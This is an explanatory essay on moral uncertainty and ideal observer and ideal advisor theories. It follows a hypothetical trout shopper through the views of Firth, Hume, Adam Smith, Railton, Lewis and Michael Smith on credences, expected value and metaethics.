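# Moral uncertainty and acting on best guesses of what an omniscient observer would value

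## Values, facts and the problem of verification

Moral uncertainty is uncertainty about what is valuable or right that would remain if every ordinary fact were known. It is a practical problem because people have to choose long before ethical arguments are settled. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* describes a seventeenth-century theological dispute over it between Jansenists, who told people to avoid any act with even a small probability of being wrong, and more permissive Jesuits, who let people act on a principle at least as probable as its rival. Secular philosophers returned to the question late in the twentieth century, but the literature was still small when MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020), in *Moral Uncertainty*, counted one earlier modern book and fewer than twenty articles that dealt with it at length.

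One response combines this literature with the older idea of an ideal observer, a hypothetical judge who knows everything and favours nobody. Under this approach, a person treats her values as estimates of what such a judge would value, and acts on them. The problem it is meant to address arises in quite small decisions.

### A trout on Fridays

Ruth, a hypothetical shopper, buys a farmed trout every Friday. Her fishmonger has started to stock a second kind, which costs £2 more and comes from a farm that stuns its fish before killing them. Ruth has no idea whether a trout's welfare is worth £2, and she is conscientious enough to read up on it.

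*Fish welfare in a changing world* (Rey Planellas, Saraiva and colleagues, 2026) reviews evidence that some bony fish have nociceptors (nerve endings that respond to damage) which react to hard pressure, extreme heat and harmful chemicals much as those of mammals do. When researchers inject acetic acid or formalin under a fish's skin, the fish may breathe faster, move less and stop feeding. Painkillers such as lidocaine and morphine reduce these changes, and larger doses reduce them more. Fish also learn to fear a light or sound that has come before an electric shock. Critics object that fish have no equivalent of the mammalian cerebral cortex, which they think conscious pain requires. Rey Planellas and colleagues answer that the pallium, a region of the fish forebrain, is the cortex's evolutionary counterpart and has a similar role in memory and emotion, so it could play a part in pain too.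 They also acknowledge that very few of the pain studies have been repeated in other species or settings.

All of this bears on Ruth's empirical uncertainty, her uncertainty about ordinary facts. Whether the trout feels anything at all is also an empirical question, though an awkward one. Rey Planellas and colleagues think that a fish's experience will probably never be directly accessible, and welfare scientists work from outward signs such as breathing rate, appetite and the state of the fins. Still, whether a trout is in pain is a question of fact, even if nobody can observe the answer. People arguing about animals can easily lose sight of this and move from "we can't know what it feels" to "it's a matter of values".

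Even if Ruth had a complete account of the trout's nervous system and knew, as no neuroscientist can promise, that a trout killed without stunning is in pain, and how much, she could still wonder whether that pain gives her a reason to spend £2. Perhaps only creatures that can reason have a claim on her. Perhaps the pain counts, but so little that almost any human convenience outweighs it. Rey Planellas and colleagues point out that finding out what different treatments do to fish does not settle how anyone should act, and their review describes many disputes that more neuroscience would not resolve. Theorists disagree about whether welfare consists in good experiences, satisfied preferences or living out one's natural capacities. Some hold that an early death harms any sentient creature because it takes away the goods the creature would have had, while others think death harms only a self-conscious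 being that can want to go on living.

This is moral uncertainty, which Andrew Sepielli describes as uncertainty about the fundamental moral significance of the facts. It isn't specific to animals. MacAskill and colleagues introduce it with Alice, who can spend £20 on a restaurant meal or on four bed nets that would protect eight children against malaria for two years. Alice knows exactly what the money would do in either case, but she doesn't know how strong her obligations to distant strangers are.

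A survey of professional philosophers gives some indication that the distinction between values and facts shows up in real disagreements. PhilPapers' *Survey Results*, from a 2020 poll with 1,785 respondents, show 89% accepting or leaning towards the view that cats are conscious and 4% against. For fish, the figures are 65% and 15%. On whether it is permissible to eat animals and animal products in ordinary circumstances, 48% say yes to both, 26% would rule out only meat, and 18% would rule out both. The respondents therefore disagree much more about eating animals than about whether mammals such as cats are conscious. That disagreement need not all be moral, since people who agree that animals feel can still disagree about conditions on farms or about whether one shopper makes a difference.

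Arguments for caution also depend on moral premises. *A Virtue of Precaution Regarding the Moral Status of Animals* addresses fish, insects and other animals whose sentience is scientifically uncertain, and concludes that a decent person at least pays attention to them and is careful. The argument starts from sentientism, roughly the view that a creature matters morally if it can feel, and Ruth might be unsure of that premise. The answer matters for a lot of animals. *Estimating global numbers of fishes caught from the wild annually* estimates the recorded wild catch at an average of 1.1 to 2.2 trillion finfish a year between 2000 and 2019.

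Ruth may also be unsure what moral claims are and what, if anything, makes them true. This is metaethical uncertainty. If a friend tells her that the trout's pain is bad, he might be reporting a fact, predicting how a good judge would react, or expressing a feeling. A person can have a lot of metaethical uncertainty and still hold firm moral views, such as being certain that torture is wrong while having no opinion on what makes it wrong.

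It also affects what Ruth's moral uncertainty is about. Someone who believes in moral facts is unsure what those facts are. *Moral uncertainty and moral realism are in tension*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, proposes replacing the phrase "moral uncertainty" with separate concepts. A person may be unsure what she would value after ideal reflection, or her values may be under-defined. If Ruth's values are under-defined, there may be no answer about the trout for her to discover.

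### Credence and expected value

Being "unsure" can mean anything from having a faint doubt to thinking a claim is as likely to be true as false, so philosophers use credences, which are degrees of belief written as numbers from 0 to 1. Ruth might have a credence of 0.8 that trout feel pain, and a credence of 0.5 that their pain, if they feel it, gives her a reason to pay more. Her credence that trout feel pain and that it gives her such a reason is then 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. Different things would change the first two credences. A good replication of the morphine experiments could raise the 0.8 to 0.9, but it is hard to see how it could change the 0.5. The decimals are not meant to be precise. MacAskill and colleagues use such numbers while saying that nothing depends on their exact values.

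Credences become useful for choosing once they meet values. The expected value of an act is the average of the values of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. Hedden, in *Does MITE Make Right?*, writes it for moral value in this form:

EMV(A) = Σ P(Oᵢ | A) × V(Oᵢ)

Here A is the act, the Oᵢ are its possible outcomes, P(Oᵢ | A) is the probability of an outcome given the act, and V(Oᵢ) is how good that outcome is.

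For example, a traveller can buy a non-refundable train ticket for £30 or a refundable one for £50, and she thinks there is a 25% chance that she will have to cancel. The refundable ticket costs £50 if she travels and nothing if she cancels, so its expected cost is 0.75 × £50 + 0.25 × £0 = £37.50. This is an average over the two outcomes, not an amount she would ever pay. The non-refundable ticket costs £30 either way, so she should buy it if money is all she cares about here. If the chance of cancelling were above 40%, the refundable ticket's expected cost would be below £30, and it would be the better buy.

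An expected value calculation needs both probabilities and values. In the ticket case, the railway company publishes the values on its website. In an example of Hedden's, someone is about to give a friend pills and can't tell whether they are painkillers or rat poison, so she is missing the probabilities. Ruth, even once she knows everything about trout, is still missing values. Philosophers disagree about whether the rules for choosing should have her assign credences to the possible values and average over those too.

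### What it would take to verify a value

Tests work where rival claims predict different things. If a fish's reaction to acid under the skin involves pain, painkillers ought to reduce it, and they do. A critic can reply that morphine might also dampen a mere reflex, and the two sides can then argue about which experiment would distinguish pain from reflex. But whether or not trout pain matters, we would expect the same nerve recordings, the same loss of appetite and the same response to morphine, so no observation of the trout is evidence either way. This is uncomfortable for anyone committed to scientific scepticism, the practice of accepting claims about the world only as far as testable evidence supports them, because she still has to buy one of the two trout.

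A morally uncertain person can't rely on her track record either. Psychologists measure overconfidence about ordinary facts by comparing how sure people say they are with how often they are right. MacAskill and colleagues report that people who claim to be 98% certain are wrong about 30% of the time. They add that psychologists can't run this check directly on fundamental moral beliefs, because fundamental moral truths, if there are any, hold necessarily, so there is no frequency of being right to measure. The nearest substitute they suggest is to watch for changes of mind. Someone who was 99% confident in one moral theory but holds another a year later was probably overconfident. This is a reasonable proxy, but it would miss people who hold a mistaken theory and never change their minds.

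All this assumes that there is something to verify, and whether there is depends on what a moral claim is.

Moral realism is the view that some things are valuable regardless of what anyone thinks or would think of them. If the trout's pain is bad, a realist says, it would still be bad even if every possible judge, however well informed, were indifferent to it. Verifying a value would then mean establishing a fact that doesn't depend on anyone's reactions to it, and realists disagree about how anyone could do that. Naturalists think moral properties are natural properties. If badness is suffering, then measuring suffering measures badness, but the claim that the two are identical still needs an argument. Non-naturalists think moral properties are irreducible, and they tend to compare moral knowledge with mathematical knowledge, which people reach by reasoning rather than measurement.

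According to response-dependence, things are valuable because suitable judges would respond to them in a certain way. The usual comparison is with colour. On a parallel account, a tomato is red because it looks red to normal observers in daylight. Verifying a value then means finding out how suitable judges would respond. A survey could do this if ordinary people are suitable judges. But if a suitable judge must be omniscient and impartial, there is none to ask, and we have to predict how such a judge would respond.

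Non-cognitivism is the view that moral judgements express attitudes, not beliefs. When Ruth's friend calls the trout's death wrong he is, roughly, voicing opposition to it, as he might by booing. Observation can't confirm an attitude, but one can check whether he is sincere and whether the factual beliefs behind his attitude are true. He may stop objecting if he learns that the farm already stuns its fish. Non-cognitivists also have trouble explaining credence, because being 60% sure looks like a state of belief. An attitude can be strong or weak, but its strength seems to reflect how bad he finds the thing, so nothing is left to represent how sure he is. MacAskill and colleagues think that moral uncertainty is a significant problem for non-cognitivists. Hedden takes no side on non-cognitivism and refers to work by Sepielli on how the question of what to do when morally uncertain arises for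 non-cognitivists too. That seems right at least in practice, since a person torn between attitudes still has to choose which trout to buy.

Error theorists agree with realists that moral judgements are beliefs about how things are, but hold that all of them are false because nothing has the properties they ascribe. On this view, "eating trout is wrong" and "eating trout is morally permissible" are both false. Any successful check on a moral claim would therefore show that it is false. Ruth could still verify what she and other people care about, and an error theorist will say that there was never anything else to find out.

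Philosophers have not converged on any of these views. In the PhilPapers survey, 62% accept or lean towards moral realism and 26% towards anti-realism, but the question offered these labels without defining them, so some of the 62% may hold views that the strict definition above would exclude. On a separate question, 21% favour non-cognitivism, 5% error theory and 21% constructivism, the view that moral truths come out of some procedure of reasoning or agreement. Response-dependence, a neighbouring view to constructivism, was not an option. A survey can't verify any of these views, but the division suggests that an outsider shouldn't treat the matter as closed.

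### The observer, the guess and the act

The proposal is that a person in Ruth's position should act on her best guess of what an omniscient observer would value. It has three parts, and one can accept any of them while doubting the others.

The ideal observer supplies the standard. Roderick Firth defined this observer in 1952 as, among other things, fully informed, impartial and otherwise a normal person. "Omniscient" here means knowing all the ordinary facts, such as what the trout feels, what the stunning equipment costs and what Ruth would have done with the £2. The observer also reacts to these facts, by minding or not minding them. The proposal leaves open whether this reaction makes the trout's pain bad or only registers that it is bad.

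Ruth cannot ask the observer anything, so she guesses by assigning credences to its possible verdicts. She might put 0.6 on the observer thinking it worth £2 to prevent the trout's pain, and 0.4 on it thinking otherwise. For her, holding a value then means having an estimate, which can be more or less accurate and which she can revise, rather than simply believing or not believing that trout matter. Somebody could think the observer is exactly the right standard and still doubt that any actual person has any idea what it would say.

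She then has to decide which trout to buy, and her credences of 0.6 and 0.4 aren't enough to determine that. She could follow the likelier verdict, or she could also consider how much would be lost if that verdict were mistaken. The two methods can lead her to buy different fish.

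## The ideal observer

People often correct their moral reactions without using a theory. A woman who is furious that a committee promoted someone else over her brother can usually see that a stranger reading both applications might have made the same choice. The idea of an ideal observer comes from taking this kind of correction as far as it will go. David Hume and Adam Smith took it part of the way in the eighteenth century, and Roderick Firth completed it in 1952.

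### Hume's general point of view and Smith's spectator

Hume traced moral approval to sympathy. We take pleasure in kind or useful people, even those who do nothing for us, because we share in the pleasure they give to others. But our sympathy varies, and pain far away moves us less than pain nearby. Hume's remedy, which Campbell (2018) describes in *The Benevolent Ideal Observer Theory*, was for everyone to judge character from a shared "general point of view" instead of from their own position. Otherwise, he argued, people would continually contradict one another and could hardly discuss anyone's character.

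Scholars disagree about whether this makes Hume an ideal observer theorist. Geoffrey Sayre-McCord argues that it doesn't, in a passage that Kawall (2006) examines in *On the Moral Epistemology of Ideal Observer Theories*. Sayre-McCord thinks almost anybody can take up Hume's standpoint, because it only involves asking how a person's character tends to affect the "narrow circle" of people around her. He argues that an omniscient judge wouldn't serve Hume's purpose, since people would disagree about its reactions as much as they disagree about the facts. Campbell thinks this defines ideal observer theory too narrowly, and calls Hume's standpoint idealised, if not fully ideal.

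Smith's version, in *The Theory of Moral Sentiments* (1759), is more elaborate. An onlooker imagines himself in another person's place and comes to feel something of what that person feels. He approves of the other person's feeling if it matches his own and disapproves if it doesn't. If a man screams at a waiter over cold soup, we imagine being served the soup, don't feel the same rage, and so disapprove of his. But real onlookers may not know the facts, or may have something to gain, so their approval is a poor guide. Ben-Moshe, in *A Defense of Modest Ideal Observer Theory*, stresses that Smith thinks people want to deserve praise as well as receive it. They therefore imagine an onlooker who is well informed and has no connection with anyone involved. Smith calls this figure the impartial spectator and identifies it with conscience.

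A spectator that people build from their neighbours' reactions may share their neighbours' prejudices. One formed among slaveholders might be perfectly fair between slaveholders and still share their prejudice against the people they enslave. Ben-Moshe therefore distinguishes a society's own impartial spectator from a universal one, which takes in the point of view of everybody an act affects. His example of someone moving towards the universal standpoint is John Newton, an English slave-ship captain who became an abolitionist. In 1788 Newton wrote that people who defended the trade were misinformed about Africans, among whom he had often slept safely in a house full of goods with only a mat for a door. He also asked his readers to imagine the voyage as the captives experienced it. Ben-Moshe acknowledges that the case doesn't show that Newton reached the universal standpoint. It does show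 that facts and sympathy together moved him away from the standards of his trade without his needing to be omniscient.

### Firth's definition

Firth's paper, *Ethical Absolutism and the Ideal Observer*, is about the meaning of moral words. His definition has this form, where P is an ethical predicate such as "wrong":

"x is P" means that any ideal observer would have reaction R to x under conditions C.

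On this analysis, if Ruth says that it is wrong to kill a trout without stunning it, she means that any ideal observer would react to the killing with something like disapproval. This reaction has to be a felt response. If it were the belief that the killing is wrong, the definition of "wrong" would be circular.

The definition is dispositional, meaning that it concerns how an observer would react. It can be true even if no such observer exists, just as a vase can be fragile even if nobody ever drops it. It is also what Firth calls absolutist, because it contains no word like "I" or "my" whose reference changes with the speaker. If "wrong" meant "I disapprove of it", Ruth could call the killing wrong, her fishmonger could deny it, and both could correctly report their own attitudes without disagreeing. On Firth's analysis, they make incompatible claims about the same observers. *Absolutist-Dispositional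 Meta-Ethics and Genuine Moral Disagreement* (2022) defends his theory on this ground.

The remaining task is to say who counts as an ideal observer. Firth lists six traits, and Ben-Moshe quotes Firth's remark that any plausible description of the observer will be "a partial description of God".

The first trait is omniscience about non-ethical facts. A judge who wrongly believes that the farm stuns its trout won't object to how they die, and Firth's observer can't make that mistake. Firth didn't limit the observer's knowledge to relevant facts, although that would seem to be enough, since the tides off Peru have no bearing on Ruth's shopping. His reason was that a fact is relevant to an act only if knowing it could change an ideal observer's reaction, so a definition of the observer that mentioned relevance would be circular.

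Richard Brandt, who debated the theory with Firth in the mid-1950s, suggested a test for which facts are relevant. A fact is relevant if vivid awareness of it would change the reaction of someone who is disinterested, dispassionate and otherwise normal. The test leaves open what else this person knows. Firth replied with the case of a man who is engaged to one woman and marries another. A judge who hasn't heard about the engagement won't react to the wedding as a broken promise, so the test counts the wedding as irrelevant even though it matters, because whether a fact changes the judge's reaction depends on what else he already knows.

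Campbell thinks he can repair Brandt's test. In his version, the judge starts with all the facts and loses them one at a time, and this is repeated in every possible order. A fact is relevant if losing it changes the judge's reaction in at least one of these runs. In his example, a husband gives his wife lilies, which make her smile because he cares and laugh because of something funny in their past. The judge approves of the gift as long as he knows about the smile or the laugh, so his reaction changes only when he forgets the second of them. Each comes second in some of the orders, so both are relevant. Nobody could carry out this procedure, but a definition only requires that it would have a result. The procedure will also count as relevant some facts that would sway only a half-informed judge, such as the bloodstains on a butcher's apron. That seems harmless, because the observer will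 also know that the man is a butcher. Firth may therefore have asked for more knowledge than he needed, but the excess doesn't damage his theory.

Firth's second trait, omnipercipience, means that the observer imagines every fact, and every consequence of every possible act, as vividly as if it were perceiving them. The trait is meant to ensure that the observer doesn't know facts without feeling their force, as a minister might know that a reservoir will displace 3,000 households but feel nothing until she visits one. Firth noted that moralists have blamed many crimes on a lack of imagination, and that we may treat strangers worse than siblings partly because we can't picture their joys and sorrows as well. Campbell disputes that the observer needs this power. He has a friend who loathes beetroot and may never have imagined enjoying it, but who buys Campbell beetroot chips because he cares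 about him. A vindictive observer, meanwhile, could use a vivid imagination to work out how to hurt people. Both points seem right, but they weaken Firth's view less than they might appear to, because Campbell's own observer cares about others by definition, while Firth's has to get its concern from somewhere, and imagination is a likely source.

An observer must also be disinterested, meaning that it has nothing to gain and no special attachment to anybody affected. Without this condition, a fish farmer who knew enough and clearly pictured the trout's death could be an ideal judge of fish farming, even if he was also thinking about the price of the stunning equipment. The observer's disinterest doesn't imply that everybody else should be impartial. Cynthia Stark, whom Kawall cites, points out that an impartial observer could approve of a person favouring those she loves.

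Someone with no stake in a case can still be angry about it. A juror whose house was burgled last month gains nothing by convicting this particular defendant, but his anger may distort his judgement as badly as a bribe would. Firth therefore makes the observer dispassionate.

The observer is also consistent. If it condemned a lie at one time and excused an exactly similar lie later, it would have no single reaction to lies of that kind, and the definition would not apply to them.

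A being could have these five traits and still be indifferent to a drowning child. Firth's last condition is that the observer is otherwise normal, so that it has the ordinary human psychology from which moral reactions come. He considered adding love and compassion but decided against it. He thought they may make someone a better person without making him a better judge, and that any help they give a judge comes from the knowledge and disinterestedness that tend to accompany them.

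### Two kinds of omniscience

An omniscient being, in the ordinary sense, knows everything, including any moral truths there are. Firth's observer is omniscient in a narrower sense, and the argument depends on this distinction.

*Ideal Observer Theories of Ethics* (Taliaferro, 2005) defines non-moral facts as those a person can know without thereby knowing the moral status of anything. For example, it is a non-moral fact that a trout is in pain. It is also a non-moral fact that many philosophers think it permissible to eat animals, because this is a fact about what philosophers believe. If the trout's pain is bad, that is a moral fact.

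Suppose the observer also knew the moral facts. The trout's pain would then be bad if and only if the observer judged it bad, but this would be true whichever way the observer judged, so we couldn't use it to work out whether the pain is bad. Asking what the observer would value would be the same as asking what is valuable. If a friend told Ruth to buy whichever trout the observer would buy, he would only be telling her to buy the right one, and she still wouldn't know which one that was.

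If the observer is omniscient only about non-moral facts, the advice to act on a best guess of what it would value has some content. Ruth can follow it by finding out what happens to the fish, trying to imagine it, and discounting her own interest in saving £2. She might do these things badly, and how well anyone can predict the observer's reaction is a further question, but doing them is different from simply consulting the moral truth. However, the observer's reaction now depends on its psychology, because its factual knowledge alone doesn't determine what it values. A moral realist may therefore doubt that such an observer would get the moral facts right.

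### Later versions

Firth's claim about meaning is the easiest part of his theory to attack. It seems to make sense to say that an ideal observer might be mistaken about a moral question. If "wrong" simply meant "any ideal observer would disapprove", this should sound contradictory, like saying that a bachelor might be married. Some defenders reply that a statement can seem coherent and still describe something impossible. Taliaferro mentions the comparison with water, which people can apparently imagine existing without H₂O, even though water is H₂O.

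Brandt's version mostly avoids the problem. Ben-Moshe explains that Brandt used the observer mainly as a standard of correctness for moral judgements. The observer's reaction settles whether a judgement is correct, whatever the person making it has in mind. Ruth can call the trout's death wrong without talking about observers, just as a carpenter can say that a plank is two metres long without talking about the speed of light, which physicists use to define the metre. A standard is enough for somebody who wants to act on her best guess of what the observer would value, because she needs something for her guess to be right or wrong about and doesn't need a theory of what moral words mean.

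Taliaferro sets out another moderate version, in which the observer's point of view is an analysis of the moral point of view. On this version, someone inquiring into a moral question aims to be impartial, to know the relevant non-moral facts and to have a felt awareness of how things are for everyone involved. One argument for it is that it would be odd to condemn an act while believing that you would approve of it if you were less biased, better informed and more aware of those it affects. The argument is modest, but it explains why the observer's view matters to some extent even to people who have never heard of the theory. In *The Environmental Ethics of the Ideal Observer* (1988), an earlier defence of the theory against Carson and Harrison, Taliaferro argues that it isn't centred on human beings. That matters for Ruth, who is asking whether to count a fish among those involved.

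R. M. Hare used a similar figure as a model of good moral thinking. In *Moral Thinking* (1981) he imagines an archangel, a being with superhuman knowledge and powers of thought and no human weaknesses such as bias towards itself. In a new situation, the archangel can work out the consequences of every option and choose a principle it would accept for all similar cases, whichever person's place it occupied. People usually can't do this, so Hare thought they should mostly follow fairly simple rules, and reason like the archangel when choosing those rules or when the rules conflict. He also held that moral judgements are prescriptions, so the archangel's verdict doesn't make anything true. In 1972 Hare had described the ideal observer as equally benevolent to everyone and cited only Firth as a proponent. Campbell points out that this was a mistake, because Firth had rejected benevolence as a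 trait of the observer.

Thomas Carson's 1984 version requires an observer who is fully informed about the case rather than omniscient. Kawall notes that by 2000 Carson had come to think that God's preferences set the standard if a suitable God exists, and that he kept a form of the ideal observer theory in case no such God exists.

Kawall defines an action as right for someone in given circumstances if and only if an unimpaired, omniscient and virtuous observer would deem it right, where deeming is a form of approval. This observer has the compassion that Firth left out, which Kawall thinks will make it sensitive to the friendships and roles of the particular people involved. The definition needs an account of the virtues that doesn't already rely on what is right. His dissertation, *Virtues, Ideal Observers, and the Foundations of Normativity*, offers one in two steps. First, psychologically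 healthy people pick the traits they consider ideal, and anyone with those traits is a semi-ideal observer. Semi-ideal observers then do the same, and the ideal observer has the traits they pick. The second step lets better judges correct the first choice, so the ideal observer doesn't simply have whatever traits healthy people admire. The account still depends heavily on who counts as psychologically healthy, and a dispute about values could easily become a dispute about that.

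### When ideal observers disagree

Two observers could have all of Firth's traits and still disagree. Both know the same facts and picture them equally vividly, and both are disinterested, dispassionate and consistent. But they are otherwise normal people, who differ in temperament. One might mind inequality more, and the other might mind waste more. When they consider a policy that makes most people richer and a few people poorer, the first disapproves and the second approves, even though neither is missing a fact or biased.

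Firth's formula refers to "any" ideal observer, meaning every one, so it gives an awkward result when ideal observers disagree about the policy. The policy is not wrong, because not every ideal observer would disapprove of it. If "right" works the same way, the policy is not right either, since not every one would approve. If such disagreements were common, most moral claims would be false.

If ideal observers can differ, one option is to relativise the theory, so that a person's moral claims refer only to observers who share her temperament or culture. Brandt defended a relativistic version in his exchange with Firth. Moral claims can then be true even when observers differ, but one person's "wrong" no longer contradicts another's "not wrong". The theory therefore loses one of the attractions of Firth's version, which treated such people as genuinely disagreeing.

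Others doubt that the observers would differ. Taliaferro cites his own earlier work, among others, as arguing that there is no reason to suppose they would. Much everyday moral disagreement comes from ignorance, self-interest and failures of imagination, and Firth's observers have none of these. But having no reason to expect disagreement is weaker than having a reason to expect agreement, and there are no observed cases to settle the question.

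Carson takes a position in between, which Ben-Moshe quotes with approval. If all ideal observers would react alike on some moral questions but not on others, only the first have objectively correct answers. Ben-Moshe finds something similar in Smith, who thought that a degree of politeness highly esteemed in Russia might count as rudeness at the French court, and that neither standard need be mistaken. Smith still condemned infanticide in ancient Greece as barbarous, even though long custom had authorised it. Carson's position seems the most reasonable of these because it keeps moral claims absolute wherever ideal observers agree, without requiring them to agree on everything.

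If ideal observers can differ, Ruth's guess is more complicated. She assumed that there was one verdict to guess when she chose credences of 0.6 and 0.4, but now she has three possibilities to consider. She might put 0.5 on all the observers thinking it worth £2 to prevent the trout's pain, 0.3 on none of them thinking so, and 0.2 on a split. On Carson's view, there is no correct answer about the £2 if they are split. More information about trout or better moral reasoning wouldn't help her with that part of her uncertainty.

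### Whether a dispassionate observer would care

Richard Henson raised a simpler difficulty in 1956. Campbell quotes him as seeing no reason to suppose that an observer of Firth's sort would approve of people's being happy rather than unhappy. Knowledge doesn't by itself make anyone care about what they know, and disinterest and dispassion remove attachments and feelings without replacing them. If the observer has no reaction to suffering, then on Firth's definition suffering isn't bad, and more information wouldn't make it bad.

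Firth's defender can reply that the last of the observer's traits is being otherwise normal, and normal people are mostly glad when others are happy and upset when they suffer. Campbell doesn't think this defence is secure, because sadists and psychopaths are human too, and if "normal" means statistically normal, a disaster that killed everyone else would make them the norm. The usual repair is to define "normal" by how people actually are now, so that later changes in the population make no difference. Even then, the standard depends on how people happen to have turned out. David Lewis, who accepted a theory of this general kind, was bothered by the thought that we might have been disposed to value seasickness and petty sleaze. We would then have said "seasickness is a value", and it would have been true. Campbell sees this as more a worry than a refutation, which seems fair.

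Another reply is that a dispassionate observer can still have feelings. The juror's anger at one burglar affects how he judges a defendant who may have done nothing. An observer could be free of grudges, jealousy and favouritism and still be distressed by pain wherever it occurs. This narrower kind of dispassion is enough to exclude the juror's bias, so a defender of Firth has good reason to settle for it.

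Some critics would drop the condition altogether. Rankin (2010) argues in *A Substantive Revision to Firth's Ideal Observer Theory* that an ideal moral reaction has to come from a passionate being, partly because passion supplies a motive to act and partly because it keeps ethical decisions within human reach. She presents this as a correction to Jonathan Harrison, whose theory she takes to require dispassion. Campbell instead reads Harrison's commentary on Firth as preferring Smith's spectator, whose sympathy stirs its passions. But an observer with passions needs some safeguard against anger like the juror's, so these critics would probably still need the narrower condition, even if they called it something else.

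Campbell's solution is to make the observer benevolent by definition. His observer cares impartially, and for its own sake, about the welfare of conscious creatures, and otherwise has the simplest psychology that its traits allow. This avoids Henson's difficulty, because the observer can't be indifferent to happiness. Two such observers would also have much less to disagree about than two otherwise normal people. But the definition now contains a judgement about what matters, so it is unsurprising that the observer's verdicts reflect that judgement. Harrison compared this kind of move to rigging an election, and David Enoch has raised a related challenge to idealising theories in general. Campbell replies that he is proposing a revised concept of moral value, not analysing the one people already have, and that readers may judge such a proposal on its merits so long as it is coherent.

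Ruth gave a credence of 0.5 to the claim that a trout's pain, if it feels any, gives her a reason to pay more. Her doubt is partly about which observer to use as the standard. If she uses Campbell's, any conscious creature's pain counts, and she only has to work out whether the trout is conscious and how its loss compares with hers. Whether Firth's observer would be moved by the trout depends on how a normal person would react to knowing and imagining everything about it.

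## The ideal advisor

Firth's observer would react to the purchase in the same way whoever was buying the trout. An ideal advisor, by contrast, is a fully informed and rational version of one particular person, and what it wants for the actual person determines what is good for her or what she has reason to do. Ruth's advisor is Ruth without her ignorance and faulty reasoning, and we ask what that version of her would want for the actual Ruth at the fishmonger's.

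The observer and the advisor can disagree because the advisor keeps the person's own concerns. Suppose Ruth cares only about flavour and money, and would still care only about them if she knew everything about trout. Her advisor would then want her to buy the cheaper fish, even if every ideal observer would disapprove. Philosophers have therefore used advisors mostly to explain a person's own good or her reasons for action, and getting from either of these to morality takes further steps.

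### Railton's fully informed self

People often want things that turn out badly for them. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, gives the example of a woman who desperately wants to marry her high-school sweetheart without knowing that they are incompatible. People also fail to want things they would enjoy, such as pineapple if they have never tasted it. So philosophers who think that a person's good depends on her desires can't simply use her actual desires. They usually ask what she would want if she knew what her options would really be like. Sobel calls these theories full information accounts and traces them to John Stuart Mill's idea that the competent judge of two options is someone fully acquainted with both.

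Peter Railton gave one of the best-known versions in 1986. He imagines giving an actual person, A, unlimited powers of thought and imagination, along with complete knowledge of his own body, mind, history and surroundings. He calls the resulting person A+. We then ask A+ what he "would want his non-idealized self A to want" if he were in A's actual situation, rather than what he wants for himself (Railton, quoted in *Can Railton Avoid the Conditional Fallacy?*, 2007).

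Railton's example is Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill in a foreign country and craves a glass of milk. He doesn't realise that he is dehydrated and that milk will be hard to digest. Lonnie's fully informed self knows this and would want him to want clear liquids instead. Railton calls this an objective interest of Lonnie's. Zhuang (2025) explains in *An Objection to Railton's Full-Information Analysis of Non-Moral Value* that, on Railton's account, non-moral values consist in natural facts that don't depend on anybody's opinion. A doctor could discover that Lonnie needs water by examining him, without considering what a fully informed Lonnie would want.

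That makes a person's good much easier to investigate than the moral claims in Ruth's case, but the example covers only Lonnie's own good. Railton gets to moral rightness by asking what would be rational from a social point of view, where the interests of everyone affected count equally. The impartiality that Firth built into his observer enters only at this step. It is also hard to see how a trout could have an advisor, because a creature that could understand what it would want for its actual self, if it had unlimited powers of thought, would hardly count as a trout.

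### Lewis on valuing and Smith on reasons

David Lewis and Michael Smith defended theories of this family in the symposium *Dispositional Theories of Value* (Smith, Lewis and Johnston, 1989). Like Firth's definition, their theories are dispositional. In his paper (reprinted in 1999), Lewis proposes that something of the right kind to be valued is a value exactly when we would tend to value it in ideal conditions. He points out that this is only a schema until someone says what valuing is, which conditions are ideal and who "we" are.

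For Lewis, to value something is to desire to desire it. If a smoker longs for a cigarette but wishes she didn't, she desires smoking without valuing it. Lewis uses "we" to mean the speaker and people with similar dispositions. He counts conditions as ideal when a person imagines the thing as fully as possible, including what it would be like to have it. Someone could therefore be wrong about her own values. She might think fame is worth having, but stop wanting to want it once she fully imagined strangers photographing her in the supermarket.

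Lewis's judge is closer to an advisor than to Firth's observer, since it is one of us with a better imagination and doesn't have to be impartial. But Lewis is explaining value in general, whereas Railton's A+ is concerned with what is good for A. *What Would Lewis Do?* (Nolan 2021) quotes Lewis describing his position as "subjectivism with bells and whistles". Roughly, whether a person is correct to call something good depends on her attitudes, though these may be attitudes she hasn't formed yet.

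Smith was interested in how moral judgements move people to act. When Ruth judges that it is right to pay the extra £2, she seems to be expressing a belief, and she also seems at least somewhat motivated to pay. But on the view of the mind that Smith takes from Hume, motivation requires a desire, and beliefs and desires are separate, so it is puzzling that a belief should bring a desire with it.

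A dispositional theory offers a solution, because it takes the belief to be about what Ruth would want. If she believes that she would want herself to pay if she were fully informed and rational, and has no desire to pay, something has gone wrong with her by her own standards. Smith doesn't claim that moral judgements always motivate, since people who are exhausted or in despair can see clearly what would be good and feel no inclination to do it. He counts this as a kind of irrationality, in the limited sense that it wouldn't happen to a perfectly rational person.

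Philippa Foot had raised a difficulty for any such connection. Someone may know that etiquette requires her to answer a third-person letter in the third person, and not care. If morality works like etiquette, she could also know what is right and not care, without being irrational. Smith replies that a person's reasons for believing an act is right are themselves reasons for wanting to do it, which isn't true of rules about letters. This is plausible for Ruth, who would probably cite the trout's pain both as what makes the purchase right and as why she wants to make it. It won't convince someone who thinks morality is a set of rules she never agreed to.

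In *The Moral Problem* (1994), Smith develops this into an account of reasons, on which a person has reason to do what her fully rational self would want her to do in her circumstances. He also argues that fully rational people would come to want the same things for anyone in the same circumstances, whatever their initial desires. If so, unusual desires wouldn't exempt a person from moral reasons, and an advisor would be nearly as good a moral standard as an observer. But nobody has observed this convergence. Smith had acknowledged in 1989 that someone could accept a dispositional theory of what moral judgements mean and still think that none of them is true.

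### Advice and example

The simpler approach of copying what a better version of oneself would do can go wrong, as Smith shows with a case he adapted from Gary Watson. A woman suffers a humiliating defeat at squash and is so angry that she wants to smash her opponent in the face with her racquet. A fully rational version of her would walk over and shake hands, but if the actual player walks over, she won't be able to stop herself from hitting her opponent. Tubert (2016), in *Sound Advice and Internal Reasons*, uses the case to separate two models. On the exemplar model, the player has reason to do what her rational self would want to do in her place, so she ought to shake hands. On the advisor model, which clearly gives the better answer, she has reason to do what her rational self would want her to do, given how angry she is, so she ought to leave the court and calm down.

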